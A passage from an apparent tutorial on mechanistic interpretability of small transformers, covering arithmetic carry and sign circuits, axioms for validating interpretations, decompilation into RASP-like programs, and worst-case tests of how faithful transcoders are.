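The last layer's MLP adds the carry at the answer position, much as in Kruthoff's models. When Quirke and colleagues gradually moved the MLP's input from "no carry" to "carry", the output changed in a single step. Changing only the carry that decides a digit changed that digit and no other. These detailed tests cover four models, and they don't show which head, if any, picks out the deciding column.

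To check that they had found enough of the circuit, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit model, where a node is a head or MLP at one position. The model retained 94% of its accuracy when the other nodes were replaced by their means, and 62% when those nodes were resampled from other inputs. It retained none of its accuracy when they kept 48 random nodes instead.

### Subtraction and the sign token

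Subtraction works similarly, with borrows in place of carries. A column's status is 1 if the upper digit is smaller, 0 if it is larger and U if the two are equal. For 325 − 329, the statuses are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the answer is negative.

The sign of the answer also affects its digits. In the units column, 5 − 9 gives 6 after borrowing, while 9 − 5 gives 4. The correct answer is −004, so the units digit should be 4. Quirke and colleagues found heads that produce both differences, and in models trained on both addition and subtraction, the same heads also produce the sum. Other heads read the operator in the question and the sign of the answer to help select the right result.

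The model selects the digits by reading the sign token, though it could use the combined borrow status. Once the model has written the sign, that token holds an intermediate result that every later position can read in the first layer.

Keeping only the mapped nodes worked less well for subtraction. In a six-digit model trained on both operations, about 50% of the original accuracy remained for positive answers and 37% for negative ones. Adding back about ten heads raised both to at least 94%. These heads deliver the borrow to the answer digits. Patching them all together changed the digit every time, but patching any one alone did almost nothing, which explains why ablating single nodes had missed them.

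Most of the nodes that these models inherited from an addition model also came to be used for subtraction. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that in language models, addition and subtraction shared on average only 9% to 20% of the 100 most important MLP neurons for each digit. The two results are compatible because a node can be a whole MLP, and two operations can use different neurons in the same MLP.

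### A model that treats + as the default

The model in *2 digit subtraction* has one layer, four heads and 512 neurons. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token, so there are no digit columns or borrows. For 46 − 16 =, the model first predicts the sign, +, and then 30.

It chooses the sign at the = token. One head attends to the first number, a, and another to the second, b. The MLP receives both, and many neurons respond to the difference. For one neuron, the input before ReLU is approximately

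−0.024(a − b) + 0.126

The formula above gives −0.59 for 46 − 16, so the neuron is off, and 0.85 for 16 − 46, so it is on. When active, such neurons raise the logit of − and lower that of +. The two numbers must therefore reach the neuron with opposite signs, which an analyst could check from each head's effective weights. An early calculation of those weights had a bug, which *2 digit subtraction* corrects, but the bug doesn't affect the formula, which comes from the neuron's recorded inputs.

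With the embeddings of both numbers set to zero, the logit is 18.6 for + and 6.2 for −. The model then always answers + and gets 50.5% of signs right, which is the share of pairs where a is at least as large as b. The constants in the model therefore make + the default, and the MLP only has to detect negative answers.

Zeroing the 270 neurons that respond most to the difference cut sign accuracy from 98.5% to 12.7%. If the model had only lost its ability to detect negative answers, it would still have scored about 50%. Zero ablation probably also removed constants that normally keep + ahead of the other tokens.

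At the next position, which holds the sign, head 3 attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller. The sign already indicates which number is larger (a after +, b after −), so the heads don't have to compare them. Replacing these two heads' attention patterns with ideal ones that put all their weight on the correct number, and removing the other two heads' patterns, lowered the loss from 0.0181 to 0.0168. The attention left out of the idealized version was therefore slightly harmful.

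The neurons' inputs at this position contain a linear part and waves in each number, and the ReLU mixes the waves, as in modular addition. Replacing all the inputs with fitted formulas of this kind lowered accuracy only from 99.94% to 99.92%. The description of the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, is less certain. Formulas fitted to these outputs gave 19.79% accuracy, which rose to 98.79% only after the terms that mix the two numbers' waves were made larger than their fitted values.

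Not every model defaults to +. When the operands were identical, Quirke and colleagues' model answered −000000 until they added more such examples to the training data. Language models often make the opposite error. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that their most common mistake on negative answers is to give the right number without the minus sign, although probes suggest that they represent the sign internally. This resembles a default of +, but text rarely marks positive numbers with a +, so the models may default to writing no sign.

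### Depth, mask and token order

| Model | Layers | Causal mask | Order of the answer | Where the carry or sign is settled | What produces the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruthoff | 2 | no | All digits at once | Second attention layer | Last MLP |
| Quirke and Barez | 1 | yes | Highest digit first | Probably the MLP, from two columns at most | MLP |
| Quirke and colleagues | 2–3 | yes | Sign, then highest digit | Several positions, from the end of the question to the answer | Last layer's MLPs |
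| *2 digit subtraction* | 1 | yes | Sign, then the whole number | MLP at the = token | MLP at the sign token |

A second layer helps because its attention can use what the first layer computed about each column. The hand-built model for ten-digit addition showed that a second layer isn't strictly necessary, but the one-layer models here didn't learn to compensate for its absence. Attention doesn't have to be trained to locate the digits either, since transformers with random fixed mixing learned ten-digit addition.

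A causal mask affects where a model can store column sums. In Kruthoff's models without a mask, the sums can form at either number's digits. In the causal version, a digit in the first number can't attend to its partner, which comes later, so the sums form at the second number's digits. Removing the causal model's decision head made it always add a carry, the same default as before.

Writing the units digit first removes the cascade problem altogether. Suppose a column has digits a and b and the model has already written its answer digit c. Then

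a + b − c = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in)

Subtracting a column's output digit from the sum of its two input digits gives 9 or 10 if the column passed on a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. For example, if 7 + 2 produced a 0, the difference is 9, so there was a carry. Without a carry, the output would be 9 and the difference 0. The model therefore only has to read the previous column, however long the chain of carries. This helps explain why Smithline and Mascioli's one-layer add-7 models, which write the units digit first, could reach 100%.

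*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a small transformer on four-digit addition in this order. The model attended mainly to the digits it was adding and somewhat less to the preceding ones. This is consistent with the method but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

In multiplication, a column can carry a number much larger than 1, and the next column needs the size of that carry. The three-valued status that works for addition therefore wouldn't be enough. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies carrying in small transformers that multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. As its title indicates, separator tokens make the carry learnable.

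## Judging whether the account is complete

After these steps, an analyst has an account of what each sublayer computes and passes on. For a small algorithmic model, the analyst can make this account precise enough to run as a program, then compare it with the network on every input.

### What a finished account has to do

A complete account should predict the model's output for every input, including those the model gets wrong. Quirke and Barez's account of addition in a one-layer transformer did this in part, by predicting which chains of carries the model would get wrong.

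Matching the model's outputs is too weak a test by itself. The two hand-built solutions to the reverse-and-add-one task give the same output for every input, so the account "attention fetches the digit and the MLP adds one" predicts every output of the second solution, even though the MLP in that solution does nothing. To catch this error, the analyst has to compare the account's intermediate values with what each sublayer writes.

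Intermediate values alone aren't enough either, because a sublayer can write output that the rest of the model doesn't use. The remaining test is to replace the sublayer with the function the account assigns to it. If the account is right, the rest of the network should still produce the same outputs.

### Four axioms

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) turn these requirements into four axioms. They divide the model into parts that run in sequence, and the account into the same number of steps. Here x_i is the model's activations after part i, x_0 is the input, and H_i is step i of the account. An abstraction function α_i turns activations into symbols, for example a vector into the digit it represents. A concretization function γ_i turns symbols back into activations, for example a digit into a typical vector for that digit.

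| Axiom | What the account computes | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | H_i(α_{i−1}(x_{i−1})) | α_i(x_i) |
| Prefix equivalence | H_i(… H_1(α_0(x_0))) | α_i(x_i) |
| Component replaceability | As for component equivalence, then γ_i and the rest of the model | The model's output |
| Prefix replaceability | As for prefix equivalence, then γ_i and the rest of the model | The model's output |

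Each match has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate the error rate on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval as ε.

The component axioms test each step on the model's real activations, while the prefix axioms test the account from the input onward, so errors can build up across steps. Suppose an account has ten steps, each wrong on a different 5% of inputs. Every step passes the component test at ε = 0.05, yet the whole chain could be wrong on half the inputs.

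### A network that solves a logic problem

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. For example, setting x₁ to true satisfies both clauses of "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". The model is 99.76% accurate on formulas with ten clauses and at most five variables.

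The first layer works as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, it attends mainly to that position and the one before it, so the position collects the whole clause. The second layer attends mainly to these positions. The direct effect of its attention on the logit for "satisfiable" is always negative and varies little between formulas, so the decision depends on the MLP.

Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons matter for that decision, and all of them push the output towards "satisfiable". Each is active mainly for formulas that certain assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so the MLP can check them all in parallel. One strongly active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so the last step is a logical OR.

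The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any listed assignment satisfies the formula. The other description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives ε as a percentage.

| Part of the model | Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
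|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Intermediate values | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| First layer | Output after replacement | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Second layer, up to the neurons | Intermediate values | 30.9 | 18.2 |
| Second layer, up to the neurons | Output after replacement | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The account of the first layer made no errors on the test formulas, so the component and prefix tests gave the same figures to this precision. The 0.004% is only the upper limit of the confidence interval.

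The simple lists predict the output better but the neurons worse, so an analyst who compared only outputs would have chosen the less accurate description of the MLP. The neuron test is strict, though, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure for the whole formula.

Some of these scores depend on the analyst's choices. The first layer passes only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. If order matters, ε rises to 84.9%. In the replacement test for the neurons, γ sets every active neuron to 2, although the threshold for counting as active is 0.5. Without this boost, ε rises to 13.5% for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees, so the strength of the activations matters, and describing neurons only as on or off leaves it out.

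The same problem is more serious for modular addition, where the intermediate values are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues retested the account Nanda and colleagues gave of their model. The account matched the model perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the output. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input. The lenient definition makes the test of intermediate values close to a test of outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it limits what the test can show about the model's internal behaviour.

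Both case studies put attention and the MLP's input weights in the same part of the model. The axioms therefore don't test whether attention or the MLP multiplies the waves in modular addition, and a perfect score is compatible with either the Clock or the Pizza. To test a claim about what each layer contributes, the analyst has to split the model at the boundary between attention and the MLP.

### Decompiling a transformer into a program

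Palumbo and colleagues had to work out their account by hand before testing it. The method of Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, instead starts with an exact account and shortens it. The account is a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP whose aggregation step uses softmax, as attention does. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a trained constant, so that everything outside softmax and the MLPs is linear.
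2. Rewrite the transformer as a program. It starts from two variables, the token and the position. Each head becomes a set of "select" and "aggregate" operations, each MLP becomes an elementwise function, and the unembedding becomes a set of tables from variables to logits.
3. Remove connections that aren't needed. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and training minimises the difference between the original and pruned models' predictions plus a penalty for every connection kept. A trained constant replaces whatever a removed connection carried.
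4. Try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, then try to replace each function with a standard one, such as "keep only the largest entry".
5. Try to replace the remaining tables with simple rules, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query".

The program from step 2 grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, it has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. To avoid writing out the longer program in full, the method first prunes whole components and then individual paths through those that remain. Both models end up with the same three-line program, which needs no MLP. Attention averages the tokens, and the resulting shares serve as the logits.

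A model needs no MLP to copy a string without repeated symbols. It needs only the two attention steps that solved the retrieval task. The first stores the previous symbol at each position, and the second finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current one. For example, after writing 23 in a copy of 14 23 6 9, the model finds the 6, where 23 is stored as the previous symbol, and copies it.

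In the sorting program, attention gives more weight to the smallest number larger than the current one, and the MLP turns the resulting mixture into a clear choice. When counting from 12 to 16, the model adds one using a table that maps the current token directly to the logits, and attention only controls where the counting starts and stops. This supports the earlier argument that a model can add one without its MLP.

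The program for matching parentheses nested up to four deep uses the start token as a unit of measurement. Attention computes the shares of start tokens, opening parentheses and closing parentheses so far. The MLP then allows another opening parenthesis only if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start

There is always exactly one start token, so multiplying by the sequence length turns this into a rule about counts.

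### Where decompilation works and fails

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the resulting program matched the model's answer at every scored position for at least 90% of inputs. Their best models for eight algorithmic tasks generalised to the longer inputs and could be decompiled. The models for copying strings with repeated symbols, for parity (whether the number of 1s is even) and for binary addition did not generalise and could not be decompiled.

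The failure on addition is weak evidence about how transformers add, because that model got only 50% of sums right even at the lengths it was trained on. For formal languages, where the model has to predict which symbols may come next, decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 models that generalised and for none of the three that didn't. LayerNorm's changing scale was important in the five generalising models where decompilation failed. A model built without normalisation, as recommended earlier for small tasks, avoids this obstacle.

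For the eight successful tasks, the researchers also trained ten models each from different random starts, using one architecture per task.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
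| Reversing, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Whether a model generalises is strongly but not perfectly related to whether it can be decompiled. Good performance also does not guarantee a short program. Six models were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. Decompilation failed for three of these six, even when the program only had to match the model on the training lengths.

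Only 19% of the MLP functions in the final programs could be replaced with a standard one. The rest remain fitted functions that the analyst has to interpret from their inputs and outputs. Because 88% of all the MLP functions take a single variable as input, this is easier than it would otherwise be. But a single variable can hold several numbers, as in the parentheses program, where the MLP compares three shares.

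Under the four axioms, decompilation is a strict test of replaceability because the program replaces the whole model at once, but it doesn't require the program's intermediate values to match the model's. The split MLPs are newly trained to reproduce the model's outputs, so they may not compute what the original MLP did. A program can also meet the 90% threshold and still miss a rare case, though the final programs matched their models on 95% of inputs on average.

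### A network that hadn't learned the intended function

Decompilation is meant to recover the program that a model runs, which may differ from the one that produced its training labels. This difference mattered in a puzzle that Casper discusses in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. A one-layer transformer sorts pairs of numbers into two classes, and the task was to find the secret function used to label them. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Casper marked the puzzle as solved with an asterisk. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had explained the network, but argued that finding the labelling function from it would be intractable.

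The numbers run from 0 to 112, and the network classifies 98.6% of all 12,769 pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two directions in the residual stream after attention were enough to predict most of its answers. If each head's attention weights are fixed at their averages, every number adds a fixed amount along each direction. The network then puts the pair (a, b) in class 1 approximately when

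f₁(a) + g₁(b) > t₁ and f₂(a) + g₂(b) > t₂

Attention does the adding, and the MLP does little more than compute the "and". Each of the four functions is just a list of 113 numbers. The network had mostly memorized, in compressed form, how each input number affects the class, and it used this to classify the pairs it had not seen. A search for the labelling function in its weights could not have succeeded, because the network computed a different function.

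The true labelling function predicts the network's output for 98.6% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for the two directions and 91.5% for the simplified rule with fixed attention. If we judged accounts only by how well they predict outputs, the labelling function would rank best, even though it describes nothing inside the network.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the account is right. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 94.1%, so the account captures most but not all of the computation. Holding the attention weights constant lowered accuracy to about 93%. They suspect that the variation in the weights only perturbs the sums and that the network learned to correct for it. Training a new model with constant attention weights would test whether the task needs the variation.

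### Accounts that fit on average

An account can have a small average error and still fail completely on one kind of input. For example, the claim that attention does all the multiplying in modular addition can't hold when a = b, as shown earlier. With a modulus of 113, these pairs make up only 0.9% of inputs, so an average would barely reveal the problem.

Ladner and Althoff make a broader version of this objection to transcoders and sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge these stand-ins by their average error on ordinary text. In one of their examples, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen concern the biological sense of "culture". After a slight rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture, so a safety check based on them could let the request through.

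Ladner and Althoff propose a worst-case standard instead. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of inputs if, for every x in the set,

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖_∞ ≤ δ

where the left-hand side is the largest difference in any entry. They also explain why stable features aren't enough. A stand-in that activated the same features for every input would be perfectly stable, but it would say nothing about the model.

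They then retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to lower this bound. This cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 most active features after a rewording. They attribute this mainly to instability in GPT-2 itself rather than to a fault in the stand-in.

The objection is weaker for small algorithmic models, where the analyst can check every input, but it still applies to anyone who reports only the average.

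*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines how the modular addition model behaves between its discrete inputs. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid used the model that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, which gets all 12,769 sums right. For each of the model's five main frequencies, they moved the first operand's point continuously in the plane of its circle and measured how the MLP's contribution to the logits at that frequency changed.

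If the model multiplied points as complex numbers, a small circle of changes in the input would become a small circle in the output. In general, a small change δ in the input changes the output by approximately

pδ + q δ̄

where δ̄ is the mirror image of δ. The Beltrami coefficient is μ = q/p. When |μ| is 0, circles stay circles. When it is between 0 and 1, they become ellipses, and above 1 the map also reverses orientation, as a mirror does.

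| Frequency | Median \|μ\| | Median ratio of the ellipse's axes | Points with reversed orientation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| 41 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 42 | 0.45 | 2.6 | 21.5 |
| 52 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

The model doesn't compute an exact complex product, although training brought it closer to one. Before training, the median was 0.94. In the trained model, the median for randomly chosen planes was 0.70, but 3 of the 20 random planes scored about as low as the real frequencies. In six training runs, 22 of 30 medians fell between 0.30 and 0.45, and four were above 0.90.

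The amount of distortion is close to what angle doubling would produce. A map that doubles a point's angle and keeps its distance from the centre stretches small circles to twice their width in one direction and leaves the other direction unchanged, which gives |μ| = 1/3. In the Pizza algorithm, the MLP doubles the angle, and this fails when the operands are on opposite sides of the circle. For frequency 14, all the reversed points lie near such pairs. The match is only suggestive, because the measured map includes attention as well as the MLP, and angle doubling doesn't explain the much larger reversed region at frequency 42.

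Fuentes and colleagues consider their results consistent with the original account, which never included the claim that the MLP's contribution would equal a complex product under continuous changes. The model's real inputs are 113 separate numbers, so an account can be correct for all of them but fail for vectors between their embeddings. This matters when an analyst uses the account to predict the effect of an intervention that creates such a vector, for example by averaging two embeddings.

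The distortion also barely correlated with how strongly the model favoured the right answer on individual inputs, with no correlation above 0.026 in absolute value. But that test used a checkpoint from the middle of training, when the model got only 51% of held-out pairs right.

### Before calling the account finished

- Seeds: repeat the analysis on models trained from several random starts, and report how many different accounts result. Copying without repeated pairs gave four programs for seven decompiled models.
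- Controls: give a rival account and a random circuit of the same size the same tests. If they score about as well, the tests are too easy.
- Held-out inputs: fit thresholds, averages and neuron descriptions on some inputs and score them on others. Report the worst class of inputs as well as the average, and separate the inputs the model trained on from those it didn't.
- Unexplained loss: run the account in place of the model and report the loss as well as the accuracy. Suppose the model's loss is 0.01, the account's is 0.05 and guessing gives 4.73. The account then recovers (4.73 − 0.05) / (4.73 − 0.01), or 99.2%, of the improvement over guessing, but its loss is five times the model's. Both figures belong in the write-up.
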